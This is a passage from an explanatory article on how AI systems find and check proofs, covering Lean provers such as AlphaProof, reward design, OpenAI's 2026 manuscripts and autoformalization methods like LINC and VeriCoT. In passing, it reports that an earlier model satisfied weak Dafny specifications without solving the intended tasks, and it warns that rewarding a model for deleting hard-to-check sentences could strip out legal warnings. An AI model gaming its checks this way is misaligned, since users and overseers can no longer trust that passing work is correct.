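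The saving depends on how accurately the model ranks the possible steps. If the right step is among the top two 95% of the time, the probability that all ten right steps are kept is about 60%. Otherwise, the program can try all 1,024 sequences without finding this proof. Keeping the top five at each step makes a miss less likely, but it leaves almost ten million sequences. Better ranking also doesn't reduce the number of steps in the shortest proof.

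A model can also write a proof from start to finish, without branching, and start again if it fails. If each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. In practice, extra attempts help less than this because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The calculation also assumes that something can pick out a successful attempt, which a proof checker can do with little computation.

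### Goals and tactics

Most trained provers work in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel checks formal proofs. A Lean proof starts from a goal, the formula to prove, and applies a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic either closes the current goal or replaces it with new ones. For instance, one tactic splits the goal "A and B" into two goals, A and B. Another splits a claim about all whole numbers into the case of zero and the step from each number to the next.

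As Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Lean tests each tactic separately and records either the remaining goals or an error. The kernel then checks the complete proof. A search program can use the tactic records to abandon a bad step at once, and a training program can turn them into rewards.

### Tree search with a policy and a value

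AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search through possible tactics (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The network supplies a policy (a probability for each tactic worth trying) and a value (an estimate of how promising the current state is). According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the network first learned from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text.

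The search builds a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. It is modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go, which repeats one round many times:

1. Starting from the root, it follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches a state it has not explored.
2. The network proposes continuations from that state and estimates its value.
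3. The program uses the estimate to update the average value of every branch on the path.

In AlphaZero the score of a branch is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found beyond the branch, P is the probability from the policy, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the program has taken this branch, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and a node with 16 visits. The program has tried tactic A, with a policy probability of 60%, 15 times and found an average value of 0.2. It has tried tactic B, with a probability of 10%, once and found a value of 0.5. A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.35 and B scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.7, so the next visit goes to B. A poor ranking slows this kind of search down, but unlike a fixed cut to the best two steps, it doesn't rule out the right step for good.

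This scheme needs one change for proofs, because a tactic may produce several goals and the proof has to close all of them. AlphaProof marks such a point in the tree as an AND node. If three goals each have an independent 80% chance of being proved, the chance of proving all three is only about 51%. Work on the easy goals is wasted if the search fails on a hard one.

The network also needs problems to train on, and people have written far too few in Lean. The developers therefore used a program to translate mathematical statements, which produced 80 million formal ones, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. A mistranslated statement can still be useful for training, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement. For very hard problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test. It generates variants of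 the problem, trains on them and returns to the original.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for secondary school students, earning a silver medallist's score. The computation took several days, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof is limited on other kinds of difficult problem, Nature Asia reports.

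### Writing the whole proof and repairing it

Tree search calls the network at every step. A language model can instead write a complete Lean proof in one go and try again if Lean rejects it. These attempts are easy to run in parallel. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Goedel-Prover, an openly available prover, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems.

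Kim and Yun collected results for provers with seven billion parameters on two standard problem sets. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains problems from undergraduate mathematics.

| Prover | Method | Budget per problem | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | whole proofs | 64 proofs | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | tree search | 3,200 expansions | 55.0% | 21.5% |
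| InternLM2.5-StepProver | tree search | 76,800 expansions | 58.5% | not given |
| STP-Lean | whole proofs | 64 proofs | 56.7% | 19.1% |

The first two rows use the same model. Tree search did better on both sets, but it had a much larger budget. The two budgets also count different things, since an expansion may add only one step. STP-Lean came close to the best tree search with 64 complete attempts, so better training can replace a lot of searching.

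After a failed attempt, a model can use the error message to revise its proof instead of starting again, so it can keep the parts that were right. Tan trained models to do this in Dafny, a language in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Allowing several rounds of correction during training raised the share of tasks with a verified solution from 9.7% to 31.1%. Tan first had to remove tasks with weak specifications, because an earlier model had learned to satisfy those without solving the intended problem.

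### Splitting the goal into lemmas

A lemma in the middle of a proof makes the search much smaller. With 30 choices per step, a ten-step proof has about 6 × 10¹⁴ candidates. If a lemma splits it into two five-step proofs, one up to the lemma and one from the lemma to the goal, each half has 30⁵ candidates, and the two together have about 49 million. The split also makes repeated attempts more likely to succeed. If each step has a 90% probability of being right, eight attempts at the ten-step proof all fail about 3.2% of the time. Eight attempts at each half take the same number of steps but leave at least one half unproved only about 0.16% of the time.

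Someone or something has to propose the lemma, which is as difficult as thinking of the definitions that shorten the pigeonhole proof. If the lemma is false, the prover wastes time on it. Language models are trained on a great deal of informal mathematics, so they are a natural source of proposals. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover of that name, from the company Harmonic, in which one part reasons informally, writes lemmas and translates them into Lean. A search program then completes the formal proofs. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems.

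Tan tested the same idea on programs that the model had to prove correct in Lean, keeping the language model fixed. Direct repair solved 46.2% of a pilot set, while a system that also split tasks into subgoals and revised their proofs solved 69.2%. These percentages match 6 and 9 out of 13 tasks, so the pilot set may have had only 13 tasks, and the size of the gain is uncertain. On a larger set, VERINA, splitting and revision solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

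### Rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that it produces more of what earned a reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that the reward for provers usually depends only on whether Lean accepts the complete proof. A proof that goes wrong in its last line therefore earns no more than one that makes no sense from the start. The common training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

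Kim and Yun use Lean's check of each tactic to give the model more detailed feedback. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics get this score even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as the continuation of a broken proof.

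The training program then subtracts the share of attempts that succeeded from each tactic's score. If one of four attempts at a problem succeeded, each tactic in the successful attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In a failed attempt, each tactic before the first error gets −0.30, and each tactic from the error onwards gets −0.35. If all four attempts failed, these values are −0.05 and −0.10, so the model can still learn from them. The program adds this amount to the usual reward for the whole attempt, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and largely determines what follows.

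Kim and Yun trained two provers in this way on 10,000 examples, limiting each check to 15 seconds. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts.

| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Reward for whole proofs | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
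| Reward for single tactics | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The largest gain is 2.5 percentage points, for STP-Lean on MiniF2F, or about six more of the 244 test problems solved. Ordinary training on whole proofs produced about half that gain. STP-Lean gained nothing on ProofNet. For the DeepSeek model on MiniF2F, the advantage over whole-proof training is no larger than the variation between runs. Without the rule about the first error, STP-Lean's score on MiniF2F falls from 59.2% to 58.2%.

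One pair of proofs suggests what the training changes. A problem from the 1960 IMO requires proving that x is less than 45/8. The original STP-Lean immediately called an automatic tactic for inequalities, which failed. The retrained model first derived some intermediate facts and then called the same tactic successfully.

Lean may accept a tactic that brings the proof no closer to completion, like the misleading steps in the puzzles about Fae. In a failed proof, such a step gets the same −0.05 as a useful one that comes before the error. A value estimate such as AlphaProof's is meant to distinguish between them, but it has to be learned and can be wrong.

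### The provers of 2026

The strongest systems are now far ahead of these seven-billion-parameter models. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of competition and graduate-level problems, according to Tan. In early September 2026, Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, led a leaderboard that Lean maintains for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved. The leaderboard counts solutions that participants choose to submit, so it doesn't compare provers using the same amount of computation.

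The methods have also moved from exercises with known answers to open questions. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from an internal version of its model Astra. The problems include two in graph theory posed by Paul Erdős. The model produced the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. All ten results have Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reports that none contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but gave no figure for unsuccessful attempts.

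Proofs about real software have so far been harder. Tan built a benchmark from a project to verify a widely used cryptography library. A proof in that project may depend on definitions and results spread over many files, and his system's early results on the benchmark were weak. Competition problems, by contrast, fit on a page, and a prover working on them rarely has to find out what a large project has already defined.

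### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They cover 372 families of results, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to OpenAI's account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. It said most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service at the time.

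The 372 families are about 9% of 4,000, but that isn't the model's success rate. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average of three hours also leaves out the computing time for problems that produced no results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

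Some of the claims are about famous questions. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate certain problems. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8; the Riemann hypothesis implies a stronger bound of 1/2. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish the collection, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

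About 42% of OpenAI's main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. For the rest, readers depend on the prose, and OpenAI warns that these results may contain errors.

On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that relied on such a mistake. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports on the remaining 719 manuscripts, 14 of which OpenAI had revised. Some revisions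 corrected citations or clarified conditions, and others repaired proofs.

Specialists had read only a small part of the collection, so the three withdrawals out of 722 cannot be used to estimate how many manuscripts are wrong. Infobae reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

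A formal proof doesn't settle every question about the prose either. In September the same model had produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked a different proof from the one people are trying to read.

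On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which bears directly on proof search. The hypothesis states, roughly, that no algorithm can decide in much less than exponential time whether a propositional formula with three alternatives per clause is satisfiable. If the disproof holds, satisfiability can be decided faster in the worst case than most researchers expected, though this wouldn't imply that P = NP. OpenAI released this argument for experts to examine. It is withholding another, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct.

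### Searching without a checker

A language model that reasons in prose has no kernel to reject its bad steps. In 2022, models tested on the ProntoQA benchmark often chose valid steps that did not lead to a proof. ProntoQA is no longer hard enough to distinguish between strong models. *Logic-LM* reports that by 2023 GPT-4 answered about 99% of the questions in a common version of it correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. Those puzzles need at most a handful of steps, and a model can solve them without much searching.

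*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), by Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to search. They trained small transformers on puzzles that amount to finding a path between linked points. Each point can stand for a statement, and each link for a rule that leads from one statement to another. With carefully chosen training examples, the transformers did learn to search. By analysing the trained networks, they found that the model computes, for every point at once, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer combines the sets from the layer before, so the range can double with every layer, for example from four steps to eight.

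The transformers had more trouble learning the task on larger networks of points, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the search step by step solved this. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues concluded that making models larger was unlikely to be enough for reliable search. They were extrapolating from small models trained on one artificial task, and language models have since been trained extensively with reinforcement learning on long written reasoning.

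The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of that year's IMO in ordinary prose. It worked under the contestants' time limits, without Lean or any other tool. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed several days and a formal checker for a lower score, though on different problems. So a formal checker is not necessary for finding proofs at this level. However, OpenAI had three former medallists grade the proofs, and it has not explained how the model searched.

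Without a checker or a human marker, a system usually chooses among its own attempts by majority vote on the final answer. At a success rate of 35%, eight attempts almost always include a right one, but if most of the wrong attempts make the same mistake, the vote picks their answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with proof on 630 competition problems, using eight answers per problem from a very small language model. A majority vote was right on 52.9% of the problems. When a prover tried to prove each candidate answer in Lean, and the vote decided only where no proof succeeded, accuracy rose to 55.6%. The paper's own prover, which considers all the candidates in a single call, reached 59.8%. Across the paper's tests, it matched the accuracy of separate proofs with about 16,000 tokens per problem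 instead of 105,000.

Voting is even riskier as a training signal, because the model then learns to agree with itself. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the model's most common answer only if Lean verifies a proof of it. If the system finds no proof, the answer may still be right, since the translation into Lean or the search for a proof may have failed. The method then gives the most common answer a small penalty and the other answers small rewards according to how often they occur, so that the model keeps learning without reinforcing an unproved consensus. In tests with three models of up to seven billion parameters, first-attempt accuracy was comparable to that from training with known correct answers.

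Sun and Saparov's puzzles with hidden axioms are a harder current test of search without a checker, and even GPT-5.4 often missed the simplest explanation. Research mathematics is harder still. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems from leading experts who had already solved them. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Each problem requires a complete argument in a specialized field, and OpenAI says that without expert review it is hard to tell whether such an argument is correct.

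## How can an argument in ordinary language be checked as a proof?

A proof checker works on formulas, but most arguments that people care about are in prose. An argument about a tax rule or a drug has to be translated into a formal language before it can be checked. Autoformalization means doing this translation automatically, and current systems use a language model for it. The checker then tests the formulas, so its result applies to the prose only if the formulas have the same meaning.

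### Proofs written in English

The first trained systems avoided the translation. ProofWriter and its predecessor PRover read facts and rules in English and produce proofs made of English sentences. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar system, PRobr, which treats a proof as a graph. In the paper's example, two facts and six rules describe an electric circuit. One fact is that the wire is metal, and one rule is that a metal wire conducts. The proof that the wire conducts is an arrow from this fact to this rule.

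PRobr has a yes-or-no variable for each sentence, one for each possible arrow between two sentences (56 arrows for eight sentences), and one for the answer. The network first predicts which sentences and arrows belong in the proof, then uses the resulting graph to predict the answer.

PRobr correctly answered 100% of the questions that need five steps, but only 72.2% of its proofs matched the reference proof. It can answer correctly with a faulty proof graph because the answer also depends on a score that the network computes from the whole text, and the graph doesn't always outweigh that score.

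Entailment trees have a similar form. The leaves are premises in English, the root is the answer, and each sentence in between should follow from the ones below it. For example, "A paper clip is a metal wire" and "Metal wires conduct electricity" lead to "A paper clip conducts electricity". The tree relies on textual entailment, a judgement that one piece of ordinary language follows from another (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025, *VERICOT*), rather than on formal rules.

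Researchers could count PRobr's faulty proofs because the dataset includes reference proofs to compare them with. A user with a new question has no reference proof, and a faulty proof in fluent English can look just like a sound one.

### Translating the whole problem

By 2023, language models could write formulas well enough for a conventional solver to do the reasoning. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages. A language model translates the problem, a solver computes the result, and a last component turns the result back into an ordinary answer. In one puzzle, five books stand on a shelf and the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes blue_book > yellow_book. It translates the other clues the same way, and the solver finds positions that satisfy them all. For other kinds of problem,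 Logic-LM uses a rule engine, a first-order prover or an SMT solver. SatLM, from the same year, has a language model write constraints for a satisfiability solver.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adds a vote over several translations. The language model translates the same problem ten times, with some randomness so that the versions differ. Prover9, a first-order theorem prover by William McCune, then tries to derive the conclusion or its negation from the premises in each version. LINC discards versions with syntax errors and returns the most common verdict (true, false or uncertain) among the rest.

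The gain was largest on ProofWriter questions with long proofs. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on questions that needed two or more steps when it reasoned in prose, but with LINC it was nearly perfect at every proof length up to five steps. The improvement came from the prover, because the models did no better when they wrote the formulas and then worked out the answer themselves.

On FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural English, LINC's advantage disappeared for the strongest model tested. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that chance could explain. The two methods failed in different ways. In one chain of thought, GPT-4 found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". In others, it inferred A from "if A then B" and B. A theorem prover makes neither mistake, and when LINC answered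 "true" or "false", it was right more often than the chain of thought. But it missed more of the questions that had one of those answers.

### How one bad clause spoils the result

Olausson and colleagues traced LINC's failures on FOLIO to the translation. In one problem, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read the book *Walden*, and the task is to decide whether Harry gains knowledge. GPT-4 translated the second premise as Reads(Harry, Walden). The rule applies only to people and books, and no formula stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book, so the prover returned "uncertain". A vote among ten translations is little help, since all ten may omit a fact that seems too obvious to write down.

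In another problem, the model compressed a description of a politician into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician. A person would infer from this name that he was German, but a prover treats it as an arbitrary label, unrelated to the predicate German in the question.

Other mistakes stop the solver. If one formula uses Summer as a property of a date and another uses it as a thing that Alex loves, the prover rejects the whole file, including the correct formulas. The most dangerous mistakes cause no error message. In one of Logic-LM's failures, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve, which the solver can process as easily as the correct one.

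The risk of a mistranslation grows with the number of sentences. If a model translates each sentence correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will translate a whole problem with five premises and a conclusion correctly about 89% of the time, but one with 18 premises and a conclusion only about 68% of the time. Natural wording is also harder to translate. GPT-4's translations ran in the solver for 99.0% of ProofWriter problems, but for only 79.9% of FOLIO problems and 32.6% of problems from the US law school admission test. When a translation doesn't run, Logic-LM uses a chain of thought instead, so its answer has no formal derivation.

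Pan and colleagues sent the solver's error messages back to the language model so that it could repair failed translations. On FOLIO, the share of translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. The solver gives an error message for a missing bracket, but not for a translation that changes "below" to "above". On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's translations ran, but Logic-LM scored only 83.2%, whereas GPT-4 had answered nearly all the questions correctly with an ordinary chain of thought.

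### Checking one step at a time

A model's written reasoning already divides an argument into small steps, so a system can translate and test each one separately. VeriCoT, the method of Feng and colleagues, does this for chains of thought. It keeps a growing set of accepted statements and handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The SMT solver Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the accepted statements. If it does, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
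3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the accepted statements. If it does, the step passes and joins them.
4. If the formula neither follows nor conflicts, the language model proposes a missing premise from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates the premise and repeats the test. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded.

Both tests use Z3 to check whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A step contradicts the accepted statements if it can't be true along with them, and it follows from them if its negation can't be true along with them.

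In the published example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model is asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and its answer has four steps.

| Step | Does it follow already? | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | no | the same statement, from the question |
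| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | no | a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth (common sense) |
| Children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. | no | children under 21 who live with a parent qualify (document) |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | yes | none |

The second step passes because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows from the broader rule in the document because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. If the last step had been that Charlie does not qualify, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction.

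Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would also report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent. By their definitions, though, this step should count as ungrounded. The added premise sets an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old is within both limits. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

The steps also need a shared vocabulary. If one formula uses `age` for Charlie's age and another uses `years_old`, the solver treats them as unrelated quantities. VeriCoT therefore shows the language model all the symbols introduced so far and asks it to reuse them. If they are not enough, the model may declare new ones and try again. After three failed rounds, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.

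### Who judges the missing premise?

Searching for a missing premise is a form of abduction and, as in PWL, the easiest premise that makes a step follow is the step itself. VeriCoT rejects candidates that contradict the accepted statements, but a false premise may not contradict any of them, so a chain could rely on the premise that the sky is purple and still pass all of the solver's checks.

VeriCoT can use a language model to judge the premises of an argument. The model checks whether a document supports the premises attributed to it, and whether common-sense premises are acceptable in context. On questions about US tax law, it approved 93.5% of the premises from the text and 83.9% of those from common sense. It rated only 77.0% of the common-sense premises as necessary for the steps they supported.

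These percentages come from a model judging what a model wrote, so the two may share misconceptions. The solver shows that the formal steps follow from the formal premises, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct. VeriCoT does give readers a short list of English premises to accept or reject, which is easier than searching a long argument for its hidden assumptions.

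Almost every chain of thought relies on such unstated assumptions. With the search for premises switched off, only 3.3% of the chains passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ (a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts), and 0.6% on the tax questions.

### What it means to pass or fail

Feng and colleagues ran the full method on the three datasets with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They define precision as the share of passing chains that end in a correct answer, so it doesn't measure whether the reasoning in those chains is correct. The table's figures for failing chains are derived from their other results.

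| Dataset | Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passing chains (precision) | Correct answers, failing chains | Correct answers, all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, a chain that passes is much more likely to have the right answer than one that fails. Passing gives little information about correctness on the other two datasets. About 86 chains passed on BioASQ and about 56 on the tax questions, so the margins of error are eight or nine percentage points, and chance could explain why passing chains were more accurate than average on both.

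A user who accepted only verified answers would reject about three-quarters of the biomedical answers and 85% of the legal ones, though most of those rejected were right. A failed check therefore means only that VeriCoT couldn't connect every step to acceptable premises, and isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. The fault may lie in the reasoning, the translation or the search for premises.

Most failing chains had an ungrounded step. In one ProofWriter puzzle, a mouse eats a tiger, and the model's chain included the claim that nothing else in the story eats anything. That claim was neither in the text nor necessary to the argument, but it was enough to make the chain fail. A BioASQ chain included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and later the claim that they let through large therapeutic polymers. VeriCoT added the common-sense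 premise that such polymers weigh more than 1,000 daltons and reported a contradiction. A reader could easily miss this contradiction, but it depends on a premise that a language model supplied.

One tax argument failed because it included the statement that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's formal language cannot express this kind of possibility. The model deleted the sentence after receiving the error, and the new version passed. The sentence was unnecessary in this case, but a system that rewards such deletions could also remove warnings that a lawyer would want to see.

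When the model revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's feedback, pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on the tax questions. Revision mostly made the reasoning easier to check and hardly improved the answers. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 percentage points on BioASQ and 1.4 on the tax questions.

Verified chains can also serve as training data when nobody knows the right answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 51.1% on ProofWriter after training on verified chains, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones. On BioASQ, the difference was 1.2 points.

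### When the model stops too early

VeriCoT checks an argument that the model has already finished. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, also let a prover take over when the model gives up. Their method, Hybrid Reasoning, has three stages:

1. A language model writes a list of derived claims, names the premises or earlier claims that support each one, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain".
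2. The system translates each claim and its supports into a small separate problem. It keeps the claims that Prover9 can derive from their supports.
3. If the model's answer was "true" or "false", it stands. If it was "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the statement in question, and then its negation, from the original premises and the claims that survived. The system changes the answer if either attempt succeeds.

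One ProofWriter problem shows why the last stage helps. Bob is cold and red, and the question is whether he is green. The rules make cold people smart, smart people furry, furry red people big, big people kind, and people who are both kind and big not green. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, correctly derived that Bob is smart, but then stopped and answered "uncertain" because it found no connection between Bob and green. The prover found the remaining steps and changed the answer to "false".

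This was the typical failure. The prover accepted 93% of the proposed steps, but on ProverQA, a set of puzzles that take six to nine steps to solve, the models answered "uncertain" on 47.4% of the questions that had a definite answer. They gave the opposite answer on only 1.4%. The models had trouble completing the proof, as the 2022 models did on the puzzles about Fae.

Canoğlu and Qara tested five models, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on four datasets. The table shows average accuracy. For "whole-problem translation", they used their own version, which has the same translator and prover as Hybrid Reasoning.

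| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Whole-problem translation | 77.5% | 71.5% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Hybrid Reasoning, before the prover takes over | 82.3% | 65.0% | 87.4% | 99.9% |
| Hybrid Reasoning, final answer | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% | 100% |

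Whole-problem translation was slightly more accurate on ProofWriter, whose short, regular sentences are easy to translate. On FOLIO and ProverQA, Hybrid Reasoning had the highest accuracy with every model.

The datasets are small, with 182 to 225 questions each. Hybrid Reasoning's lead of 5.3 points over Logic-LM on FOLIO amounts to about ten questions per model. Averaged over the five models, its leads on FOLIO and ProverQA are statistically significant. It beat Logic-LM with every model on both datasets, but of these ten results, only GPT-5 Nano's on FOLIO remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Errors in the datasets add uncertainty. Canoğlu and Qara left out 22 faulty FOLIO problems that LINC's developers had identified, and they believe that at least one of the remaining official answers is wrong.

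Much of the improvement comes from using the prover, even without the checked steps. When the prover received only the original premises, accuracy still rose to 86.9% on FOLIO and 77.0% on ProverQA. Adding the checked steps raised accuracy by a further 1.5 and 1.8 points, but lowered it by 0.6 points on ProofWriter. The check matters more for keeping rejected steps from the prover. When the system gave the prover every step the model had proposed, including the rejected ones, the number of correct answers it changed to wrong ones rose from 19 to 89.

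### Right answers from contradictory formulas

In all, the prover changed 378 answers of "uncertain". Of these changes, 326 corrected a wrong answer, 19 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 33 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Canoğlu and Qara examined the formulas behind these changes and found that 41 of the 52 wrong results came from premises that contradicted each other after translation. Prover9 proves a statement by assuming its negation and deriving a contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, it can derive a contradiction without using the negation, so it can "prove" any statement.

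One wrong proof came from a mistranslated "either … or". The premises state that anyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves, and that Michelle can't. In the puzzle, "either … or" excludes people who do both, but the translation included them. Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box, so the mistranslated rule implied that she can express herself, which contradicted the premise that she can't. Any statement can be proved from contradictory premises. The prover tries a statement before its negation, so when asked whether Michelle is creative, it "proved" that she is, although the right answer is that she isn't.

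Contradictory premises also produced 28 of the 326 corrections. Those answers were right only because the statement happened to be true. The system could refuse to change an answer whenever the premises conflict. On ProverQA, this would raise the share of changes that are correct from 78.4% to 96.4%, but it would lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points because the lucky answers would be lost. That loss is worth accepting if the goal is a proof rather than a high benchmark score.

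The check on single steps also has a gap. It accepts a claim that follows from its stated supports even if the prover rejected one of them, so an accepted claim may not follow from the original premises. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted claims had a rejected support. In one problem, the prover rejected two steps about Subway because the problem has no premise that Subway is a restaurant, then accepted three later steps that rested on them.

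The prover also never changes a model's answer of "true" or "false". In one problem, the premises say that Beijing is in northern China, and the question is whether it is in southern China. The model answered "false". The prover rejected its reasoning because no premise states that a city can't be in both, but its answer was kept. The official answer is "uncertain", though most readers would probably agree with the model. Of 83 confident errors like this one, 58 relied on a match between claim and conclusion that was missing or had failed its check.

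Even so, the share of steps that pass partly indicates how far to trust a model. On FOLIO, the models' own answers were right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did. On ProofWriter, the figures were 91.3% and 65.5%. Canoğlu and Qara recommend whole-problem translation to users who need a certificate for each proved answer, and their own method to those who mainly need accuracy.

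### A commercial checker

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a fixed set of rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer first uploads a document, such as a personnel policy or the conditions for a mortgage. Language models extract variables and formal rules from it. A fidelity report scores how fully and accurately the rules cover the document, and links each rule and variable to the sentences it came from. The customer reviews this report and corrects the rules.

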